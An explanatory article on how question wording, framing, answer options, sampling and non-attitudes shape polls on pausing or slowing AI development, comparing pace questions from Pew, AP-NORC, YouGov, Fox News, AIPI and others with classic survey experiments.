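# Question wording and framing effects in polls on pausing or slowing AI

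## How the wording of a poll question can change the answer

Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public whether companies or governments should pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and most of their polls report majorities for some kind of restraint. Some questions are about a halt of a few months, some about a permanent ban, and some only about whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question describes a choice. Much of the disagreement over these polls is about how far framing effects account for the majorities.

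Three proposals show the range of measures at issue. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and would also halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to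 say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Even supporters use the terms inconsistently. A pause is a temporary halt to some kinds of AI development, with a set length or a condition for ending it. A moratorium is a formal suspension, and US politicians have used the word for halts to AI development, to state regulation of AI and, in the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), to building work. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) presented the October statement as a call for a ban. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists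 Call for a Prohibition* (2026), that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

"Superintelligence" has no fixed meaning. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. Under that definition, a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A respondent who hears only "a ban on superintelligence" cannot tell which definition is meant.

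### Split-sample experiments

Suppose one poll finds 70% support for a pause on AI, and another poll four months later finds 55% support for a ban. The 15-point gap might come from the change of word, but it might equally come from four months of news, differences between the people the two firms reached, earlier questions in each interview, or a "not sure" option that only one firm offered. For this reason, *Writing Survey Questions*, a methods guide from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, recommends identical wording and a similar place in the questionnaire when pollsters compare results over time. Even then, a change in interview method can affect the results. Pew's move from telephone interviews to an online panel disrupted some of its long-running trends, particularly on sensitive topics and on questions where people used to volunteer "don't know" over the phone.

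A split-sample experiment rules out these rival explanations. The pollster writes two versions of a question and randomly assigns each respondent in a single poll to one of them. (*An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, uses the older name, split-ballot experiment.) Both groups, or arms, answer in the same week and after the same earlier questions. Because assignment is random, the arms should be similar in age, party, interest in technology and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause.

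Comparing answers to two versions of a question isolates the effect of a wording change only when the versions differ in one respect. If one group reads about a six-month pause on training large models and the other about a permanent ban on superintelligence, the verb, the duration and the target all change, and nobody can tell from the result which of them moved people. The Sanders-Casar bill is awkward to poll for a related reason. Sanders described it, in a post that Axios quoted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, as an immediate pause on advanced development together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Pollsters call a question about the whole package double-barrelled, because a respondent who likes one half and dislikes the other can't answer it accurately.

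An experiment cannot identify the correct wording of a poll question. In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% favoured a law letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured one letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". The seven-point gap is good evidence that the words matter, but it does not show that either figure is the public's real view. The position of a word on the screen can also matter. When YouGov tested a grid of items under a shared heading, the answers matched respondents' ideology in the expected way only after the researchers moved "ban" from the heading into the items.

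### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers use "framing" to mean two things, which Druckman distinguishes in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001). Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words, while emphasis framing draws attention to some considerations and not others.

The standard demonstration of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same story with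 the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, so the two groups faced identical choices, and every programme had an expected 200 survivors. The share preferring the certain option was nonetheless 50 points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost adds less to how good or bad the outcome feels. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the sure rescue to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Losing 400 feels more than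 two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing everyone to the sure loss. The respondents were students filling in brief questionnaires in classrooms, although Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

With equivalence framing, an AI poll might describe the same rule as one that "leaves 95% of AI companies free to carry on" or as one that "stops 5% of AI companies". With emphasis framing, a poll might use different introductions to the same question, such as "Should the government pause development of the most advanced AI systems for six months?" One group of respondents would first read that some researchers fear such systems could escape human control. Another would first read that some researchers expect such systems to speed up the search for new medicines. The introductions could both be true, but they bring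 different things to mind.

The distinction affects what we can conclude about respondents. Someone who would switch programmes in the disease problem has contradicted themselves, but someone who would favour the AI pause after reading about loss of control and oppose it after reading about medicines may be weighing a relevant point they had not considered. Druckman concludes that the research shows some isolated cases of incompetence, but that people mostly use frames in a reasoned way.

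Druckman also warns against counting a difference in answers as an equivalence effect unless the versions of the question are logically equivalent. "Forbid" and "not allow", a pair from well-known experiments, are arguably equivalent, but "pause" and "ban" are not, since someone can consistently back a six-month pause and oppose a permanent ban. Mentioning a policy's downsides raises the same difficulty. In January 2003 Pew Research Center found 68% in favour of military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% in favour "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". A respondent who expected a short war could sincerely say yes to the shorter question and no to the longer one.

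*Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact* (Greenberg and Harris, 2022) describes a randomised test that asked 1,350 mostly conservative Americans whether the country spends too little on its military. Among respondents who had just read the military's share of all federal spending, 62% said too little. Among those who had read its share of discretionary spending, 26.5% did. Both figures were accurate, but the second makes the same budget look larger because discretionary spending is a smaller total. These were the highest and lowest results among the experiment's eight information conditions.

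Framing effects are more modest across the wider literature. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour.

### The format of the question

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes the same tendency to answer "true" or "yes", and finds that it distorts estimates of how many people hold a belief. Pew Research Center reports that the tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and when an interviewer is present. Suppose 10% of people agree with any statement, and the rest split 55 to 45 in favour of pausing AI. Then 59.5% will agree that AI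 development should pause, and 50.5% of a matching group will agree that it should not. Pew's remedy is to offer a choice between opposing statements.

Question order works partly through salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds when they answer. Druckman recounts an early Cold War experiment in which 36% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the country to report as they saw fit. That rose to 73% among people who were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, apparently because the earlier question made them think about fairness. Order can also increase the differences between answers. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 78% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country, but 88% were when the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance. A poll that asks about job losses, deepfakes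 and bioweapons before asking about a pause on AI may therefore get a different answer from one that asks about the pause first, even if the wording is identical. Shuffling the order for each respondent spreads such effects evenly but does not remove them.

A balanced question gives an argument for each side before asking for an opinion. For example, it might say that supporters of a pause think it would allow time to make AI safe, while opponents think it would let China take the lead. Amsalem and Zoizner's result on competing frames supports this format, since each argument weakens the other's effect. But the pollster still picks the arguments, and the question can favor one side if its argument is much stronger. People who have just read two arguments about an AI pause have also probably thought about it more than most of the public ever has, so their answers are closer to what the public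 would think after a very short debate than to what it thinks now.

Offering a middle option can change a poll's result more than changing an adjective does. In the military spending test, Greenberg and Harris gave about half the respondents three choices, and 30.0% said "too little", 27.2% "too much" and 42.8% "about right". The others could choose only "too little" or "too much", and they split 60.9% to 39.1%. The lead for "too little" was therefore almost 22 points instead of about 3. People who would have chosen the middle option did not divide evenly without it, so dropping the middle group and rescaling does not give the two-option result. The same could easily happen with a question about the pace of AI development that omitted "about the right speed".

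People who answer "not sure" are saying that they have no opinion, not that they hold a moderate one. In a forced-choice question, which offers no middle or unsure option, some of them will make up an answer on the spot. These answers are called non-attitudes, and there could be many of them in polls about halting frontier AI training, a subject new to most people. Pollsters can also change the headline figure by leaving out unsure respondents. If 48% favour a measure, 32% oppose it and 20% are not sure, a pollster can truthfully report 60% support among those with an opinion.

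### Panels and sampling error

Most polls now run online, with people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Probability panels, such as Pew's American Trends Panel, invite households drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, like postal addresses. Opt-in panels are much cheaper and consist of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement and for small rewards. Pollsters then weight the answers from opt-in panels, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. People who enjoy online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, which would matter for a poll on AI.

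Random assignment keeps the comparison between wordings valid even in an opt-in panel, but it doesn't make the overall level of support representative. Greenberg and Harris recruited their respondents online and deliberately sought out conservatives, so their 60.9% is not an estimate of American opinion on the military budget. The jump from 30.0% is still solid evidence of how the missing option affected these respondents. Applying the size of that jump to the whole country requires assuming that other people would react to the change in much the same way.

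Luck in the draw remains, and a formula gives its size. If support is about p in both arms, and the arms have n₁ and n₂ respondents, the standard error of the difference between them is

√( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ )

Each term is the sampling variance of one arm's percentage, and the variances add because both arms are subject to chance. With two arms of 500 people and support near 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, each term is 0.00048, and the standard error, which is the square root of their sum, is about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 6 points, either way. If one wording gets 60% and the other 55%, the data are therefore consistent with the wording having no effect, but also with an effect of 10 points.

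News reports usually print the margin of error for the whole sample, which for these 1,000 people would be about 3 points. The margin on the difference between two halves is twice that, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 2,000 people in each group. Small groups were enough to detect the 50-point shift in the disease problem, which had a margin of about 10 points by the same calculation, but most wording changes in opinion polls shift answers far less.

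Weighting widens the interval, because a sample in which some people count more than others gives less precise estimates than an equally weighted sample of the same size. If each arm of 500 is worth only 350 equally weighted respondents, the interval grows from 6 points either way to about 7. Subgroup intervals are wider still. With 150 Republicans in each arm, the interval on the wording effect among Republicans is about 11 points either way before weighting. For the difference between that effect and the effect among an equal number of Democrats, it is about 16 points either way.

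## The case that the public wants AI slowed however it is asked

Some people who follow these polls conclude that the public wants AI slowed, however the question is worded. They argue that wording could explain a lopsided result in one poll, but does not explain well why different kinds of pollsters, using different words in different years, keep finding far more people for slowing AI than for speeding it up. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the US advocacy group Public Citizen, describes voters' opposition to AI development as "consistent across dozens of polls". In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post on 2023 data, the US research organisation Sentience Institute combined its own survey results with a poll in which 72% of Americans preferred slowing AI down, and called the combination "clear evidence" of public support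 for slowing.

### Pace questions

Questions about the speed of AI development, or pace questions, are useful for this argument because they mention no policy, danger or cost, so a sceptic can point to fewer words that might have swayed the answers.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right.

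Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 members of its own probability panel a similar question in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% answered "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 19% "at about the right pace", while 16% were not sure. Pew varied whether "too quickly" or "too slowly" came first, so their order cannot explain the gap between them.

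YouGov asked its opt-in panel about the pace of AI twice in the spring for The Economist. On 9–11 May, 71% said AI was moving too fast (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, with slightly different wording and an added "don't know" option, 65% did. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January, drawn at random from a national voter file, and asked about the use of AI rather than its development. In that poll, 59% said "too quickly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

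The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey offers an earlier measure of opinion. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) describes its supplementary wave, which questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. In that year's survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it was too slow.

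| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues (AIMS) | May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
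| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

A dash means the pollster did not report that share. The last column is recalculated using only respondents who chose one of the three substantive answers.

"Too fast" leads "too slow" by at least 46 points in every row, and the rows cover probability panels, an opt-in panel and a voter file. Differences by age and party are much less consistent. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say "too fast" (79%, against 64% of adults under 30), but the Associated Press described under-30s as more concerned than people over 60 in its September poll. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll and only 9 in YouGov's.

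The share saying "too slow" also varies, from 1% to 8%. The two highest figures come from AP-NORC and Fox News, which both reported on the pace of AI in the United States specifically. Mentioning the country may remind some people of competition with China, but this is a guess, since these polls differ from the others in several ways.

### Whether opinion has moved since 2023

The rise in the raw figures, from 49% in 2023 to between 59% and 71% in 2026, is weak evidence of growing concern about the pace of AI, because different organisations asked different samples in different words. Pew's results list no earlier reading for its pace question, although they do for several other questions in the same survey. If unsure respondents are excluded, the AIMS figure from 2023 and the Fox News figure from 2026 are both 60%.

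Questions that pollsters have repeated in the same words show a flatter trend. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in summer 2023. The big increase came earlier, from 38% in December 2022. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The most recent movement has been towards pessimism. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

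These series suggest that wariness was already widespread by mid-2023 and has lasted, although concern about AI is not the same as a view about its pace. The persistence of this wariness gives the argument some support. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in early 2026. If the wariness of 2023 had come mainly from unfamiliarity with the subject, it should have changed more over that period.

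### How the answer options change the headline

In Pew's poll, 84% of respondents gave an opinion, so leaving out the "not sure" group raises its figure from 63% to 75%. AP-NORC's figure rises only from 64% to 65%, because its three answers add up to 99% and there was almost no unsure group to leave out. Two polls with nearly the same headline figure can therefore differ by about 10 points among people with an opinion.

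YouGov's two polls provide an approximate test of the effect of offering a "don't know" option. YouGov (2026) compared the two results and called the questions similar. In the later poll, which offered the option, 12% chose it, while "too fast" was 6 points lower than in the earlier poll, "right pace" 5 points lower and "too slow" 1 point lower. So people who would have said "don't know" seem to divide about evenly between "too fast" and "right pace" when they have to choose. However, the polls were three weeks apart, and YouGov did not assign the wordings at random. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is about 5 points, and the 6-point drop in "too fast" is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

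The share who said AI was moving too fast fell most among independents, from 69% to 59%, and barely changed among Republicans (68% to 66%). In the second poll, about a fifth of independents chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace". Almost all of them must have said "don't know", because hardly anybody in the whole sample said "too slowly". A poll without a "don't know" option will tend to overstate how settled independents' views are.

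Taking away the middle option has a larger effect. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a US advocacy group, asked 1,053 people online whether progress in AI should be going faster or slower. With no other answer available, 83% chose slower and 17% chose faster. The document is dated 3 May without a year, but 2024 is very likely, because AIPI weighted the sample to the 2020 election and launched in August 2023, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023).

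The 83% is the highest figure for slowing in any of these polls, but opinion in that poll was less one-sided than in Pew's. People who wanted AI slower outnumbered those who wanted it faster by about five to one, whereas in Pew's poll "too quickly" outnumbered "too slowly" by about thirty to one. Many people who are content with the current pace apparently choose "faster" when they have no middle option.

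*More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), by the survey company Verasight, used a seven-point scale with a midpoint instead of a forced choice. In January 2024, Verasight told 1,000 adults that some people want to speed AI up because it will improve lives and enrich economies, while others want to slow it down because of safety risks and disruption to jobs. When asked to place themselves on the scale, 47% chose the slowing side, 24% the speeding-up side and 29% the midpoint. The 23-point lead for slowing was about a third of the 66-point lead in AIPI's forced choice.

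Verasight changed both the scale and the introduction, so the effect of each is unknown. Results vary even more among the 2023 polls collected in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). Public First, a polling company, found 33% for slowing AI development, 39% for continuing at around the same pace and 11% for accelerating. Data for Progress, a US polling organisation, found 56% agreeing with a message in favour of slowing and 35% with a message against it. In an AIPI poll that first presented brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". Slowing was more popular than speeding up in each poll, but support for it ranged from a third of respondents to more than four-fifths.

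### What "too fast" commits people to

Questions about whether AI is developing too fast don't measure what respondents want done about it. Someone who says it is might want companies to slow down, might want schools, employers and regulators to speed up, or might think the pace is regrettable but impossible to change.

AIPI's May survey shows how much this can matter. It also asked the people who answered its forced choice whether it would be a good thing "if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed". Only 50% agreed, while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. At least a third of the whole sample therefore wanted AI to go slower but did not agree that stopping or significantly slowing it would be good. Acquiescence cannot explain the lower figure, because it would if anything have raised agreement. The simplest explanation is that many people want a modest slowdown. In 2023, 62% agreed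 with the same statement in an AIPI poll that YouGov conducted, but the survey provider has since changed, so the difference may not reflect a fall in support.

AP-NORC's respondents also had mixed priorities. 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about half said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Those answers are compatible, but a politician who heard only the first would misjudge what these voters want.

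It is also unclear what people have in mind when they judge the pace of "AI". Pew asked its February respondents to name the first type of AI they thought of. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. The proposals for a pause or prohibition concern training the most advanced systems, and someone who is tired of seeing chatbots in every app may have no opinion about that.

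Journalists sometimes add a meaning that the question did not contain. Citing the Fox News poll, RealClearPolling wrote that voters overwhelmingly thought AI was "moving too fast for the government to properly regulate it". Fox News had asked separately about AI's pace and about confidence in federal regulation, but had not asked whether AI was moving too fast to regulate. The Quinnipiac poll is easy to misread in a similar way, because the 51% who said that AI was moving faster than they had expected could include people who welcomed the speed.

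### Whether the pollsters share a slant

Many of the most quoted figures come from organisations that want AI slowed or regulated. TIME describes AIPI as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, made a similar point about AIPI in its 2023 review and warned that Public First and Data for Progress might also have agendas. AIPI's 82% result came from a question that described one option as deliberate and the other only as fast, which is a fair example of what critics worry about.

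But polls that aren't run by campaigners can also use loaded wording. In 2025 the Axios Harris poll asked whether businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, or advance rapidly even if they made mistakes. Respondents chose the slower option by 77% to 23%, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported majorities for that option in every generation, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers. Few people will choose making mistakes over getting it right, so the result reflects views on carefulness more than views on speed.

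A bias shared by the pollsters cannot easily explain the answers to questions about the pace of AI. Pew takes no policy positions, and a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the Fox News survey together. Neither Pew nor the Fox News pollsters have an obvious reason to exaggerate public support for slowing AI.

Shared wording is a more serious problem than shared politics. All six polls in the table offer nearly the same three answers, and two use almost the same phrase, "advancing too quickly". If this format encourages complaint, perhaps because "too fast" is a familiar thing to say about any new technology, every pollster who uses it will get the same error. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than six independent findings. The polls that use a different format are therefore better evidence for this argument than another pace question would be, even though they show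 smaller leads for slowing.

One question produced the opposite result. In June 2024 America's New Majority Project (2024) told voters that slowing AI in the United States could let China become the world leader, then asked whether rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More voters chose Chinese leadership, though someone could fear that more and still want AI slowed. Even so, "however it is asked" is too strong if it covers every question that weighs the pace of AI against something else people care about.

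### Whether wording could reverse the gap

Defenders of this reading can argue that the gap between "too fast" and "too slow" is far too wide for ordinary wording effects to reverse. In Pew's poll, if every respondent who chose the right pace or was not sure had said "too slowly" instead, the result would still have been 63% to 37%. A new wording that left those other answers unchanged would have to move about 31% of all respondents from "too fast" to "too slow" to reverse the result. Results for Pew's two assisted-dying questions differed by only 7 points, although those for the most extreme conditions in Greenberg and Harris's military spending test differed by about 36.

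This reply holds for the comparison between slowing and speeding up, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that most people want AI slowed. A 15-point shift would turn AP-NORC's 64% into a minority, and slowing had no majority in Verasight's or Public First's polls to begin with. A legislature deciding whether to restrain AI companies is also usually choosing between slowing them and leaving them alone, so people who are content with the current pace count against slowing. Counted that way, slowing leads 64% to 35% in AP-NORC's poll but trails 47% to 53% in Verasight's and 33% to 50% in Public First's.

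## The case that polls create much of the support they report

Sceptics question whether most people have an opinion on slowing AI for a poll to measure. They think many of the answers are non-attitudes, which people form from the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about AI in April 2023, wanted further work to check that its own questions were not collecting "pseudo-opinions". Most of the evidence for the sceptics' view comes from research on other subjects, so their case depends largely on how well those findings apply to AI.

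Polls on an unfamiliar measure can diverge widely, as three did in spring 2022 on a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. According to MR Online, ABC News and Ipsos found Americans against it by 62% to 37%, Public Opinion Strategies found them in favour by 61% to 26%, and Yahoo and YouGov found them in favour by 48% to 27%. MR Online argues that these pollsters recorded reactions to what they had just told people, not opinions people already held. The polls were weeks apart and reached different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the margins in the first two differed by 60 points, more than AP-NORC's 56-point gap between the answers "too fast" and "too slow" on AI.

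### Opinions made up during the interview

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic version of this argument in 1964. As Smith recounts in *Nonattitudes* (1981), Converse studied a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers to the same question two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5, yet the totals on each side barely moved. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. Real changes of mind should also accumulate over time, but answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and picked a side at random, either to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer.

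Converse's model divides the public into people with fixed opinions and people who guess each time they are asked. Suppose 30% of a panel changes sides between the first two interviews. Only half of the guessers should change sides by chance, so the model implies that 60% of the panel is guessing. In the third interview, half of those who switched should switch again, because they are all guessers. The 70% who gave the same answer twice include 30% who did so by luck, so only about a fifth of this group (15 out of 70) should switch. The model matched the observed correlations almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and it came close on the other questions.

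In Converse's panel, totals stayed stable while individuals kept switching their answers. The same could be true of the steady share of Americans who tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI, so that steadiness is a weaker reason to take AI polls at face value.

Later researchers disputed how much of the switching was due to the respondents. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same panel in 1975 and attributed most of it to questions that were too crude to measure opinions reliably. Smith thinks that opinions lie on a continuum, from no opinion through vague leanings to firm positions, and that ignorance of the facts doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. A conservative who objects to minimum wages on principle can sensibly oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, someone who distrusts technology companies can support a pause on AI without knowing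 how those companies train a model.

John Zaller offered a different explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold partly conflicting considerations on most issues, rather than a single ready-made opinion, and answer based on whichever ones come to mind at that moment. If someone has ten thoughts about AI, six for a pause and four against, and answers according to the first one that comes to mind, they will support a pause 60% of the time and give the same answer in two separate interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Their answers will look almost like those of Converse's guessers, but will still contain some information about what they think.

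On this account, a pollster can change people's answers by changing what they are thinking about. HuffPost describes a YouGov poll from March 2014, after Russian troops had occupied Crimea, in which 21% of Americans said the United States should get involved in Ukraine. The figure was 29% among people who had first answered a question comparing Vladimir Putin's actions with Hitler's and another asking whether inaction would be appeasement. A question about AI that begins with a warning from technology leaders could have a similar effect.

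### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The most direct evidence of non-attitudes comes from questions on which nobody could have an opinion. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. The question, reproduced in Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*, said that some people wanted the act repealed and asked whether respondents agreed. A third of respondents took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with two real but very obscure bills, on which 31% and 26% of a national sample gave opinions.

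In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-sample experiment with three invented issues. They attributed the opinions people gave largely to the pressure interviewers create by how they ask questions and handle "don't know". This pressure affects answers on real issues too. According to Smith, the share of people who say "don't know" typically rises by 20 to 25 points when the question offers that option.

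More recent polls found fewer people willing to judge an imaginary law. In 2014, 24% of Americans told HuffPost and YouGov whether to repeal the non-existent Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005, with 12% on each side. When YouGov revived the Public Affairs Act in Britain, 18% gave an opinion, again divided equally, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

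Those even splits weaken the sceptics' case, because if people without opinions divide equally, they pull a poll's result towards 50–50 and cannot produce a large majority for slowing AI. Respondents also seem to distinguish subjects they recognise from ones they don't. At least two-thirds declined to judge the invented laws, but only 12% to 16% chose "don't know" or "not sure" when YouGov and Pew offered such an option in questions about the pace of AI.

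People who make up an answer sometimes base it on the wording of the question. Many of Schuman and Presser's respondents guessed from the name of the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, that it was meant to curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. Someone who has never heard of a proposal to pause AI until it is safe can tell from the words that it is a precaution, and may support it for that reason. If 30% of respondents did so and the other 70% were evenly divided, the poll would report 65% support.

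Naming a measure's supporters can also change how people respond to it. Among British Labour voters, 12% were for repealing the Public Affairs Act and 11% were against. Among those who read that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. Among those who read the same about Labour politicians, 19% were for it and 4% against. Jones cautions that the groups were small, but found a similar pattern among Conservative voters and a stronger one in the United States. An AI poll that mentions Senator Sanders may therefore also measure opinions of him.

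### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Changing one word can matter just as much. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, half of the respondents were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half were asked whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the figures as 62% and 46%, apparently because it includes people with no opinion in the total. The two pairs of figures agree if about one person in six had no opinion.

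Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute this gap to indifferent people, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Someone who doesn't care either way will endorse neither forbidding something nor allowing it, and so answers "no" to both questions. If that is right, Rugg's figures imply that 21% were indifferent, since 54% would forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them. Their "no" to the "forbid" question counts as opposition to a ban, while their "no" to the "allow" question counts as support for one.

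Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's test in 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in all, and the effect was one of ten, out of 13 tested, that replicated consistently. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. The same survey found almost no gap on a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says double-digit differences of this kind are the exception.

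Some wording effects also depend on the country. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found 65.8% of Americans willing to let someone speak publicly against religion, and 71.7% willing to let them have "the freedom" to do so. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, tested the same change on 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the word raises support only where people place special importance on freedom.

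None of these experiments was about AI, so they cannot show how large the gap would be for a pause or a prohibition. They do suggest that more people would probably say companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence than would say the government should forbid it. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* tested the two words in Poland on opinions about genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. Participants read arguments on both sides, and those considering whether to forbid something moved further from their original position than those considering whether to allow it. If AI is similar, opinions about a ban may be easier to change during a campaign than opinions about permission.

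### What "AI" calls to mind

The word "AI" may cause more trouble than the verb. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans almost equally divided on whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned about AI as excited about it. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* tried to explain the contrast by asking 500 US adults the Ipsos question on 30 October 2025, then having an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of.

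50% agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Most people had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. They differed more in whose benefits they had considered. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

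Second Raven claims that the outcome depended entirely on what people were thinking about when they read "AI". The study cannot show this, because it sorted people into the two groups by what they said in interviews after they had answered, rather than assigning them at random. Dislike of AI may have come first, leading people to follow the news about layoffs and surveillance more closely, or to mention those subjects as a respectable justification for an answer they gave on instinct. A proper test would ask a random half of the sample to think about society before answering.

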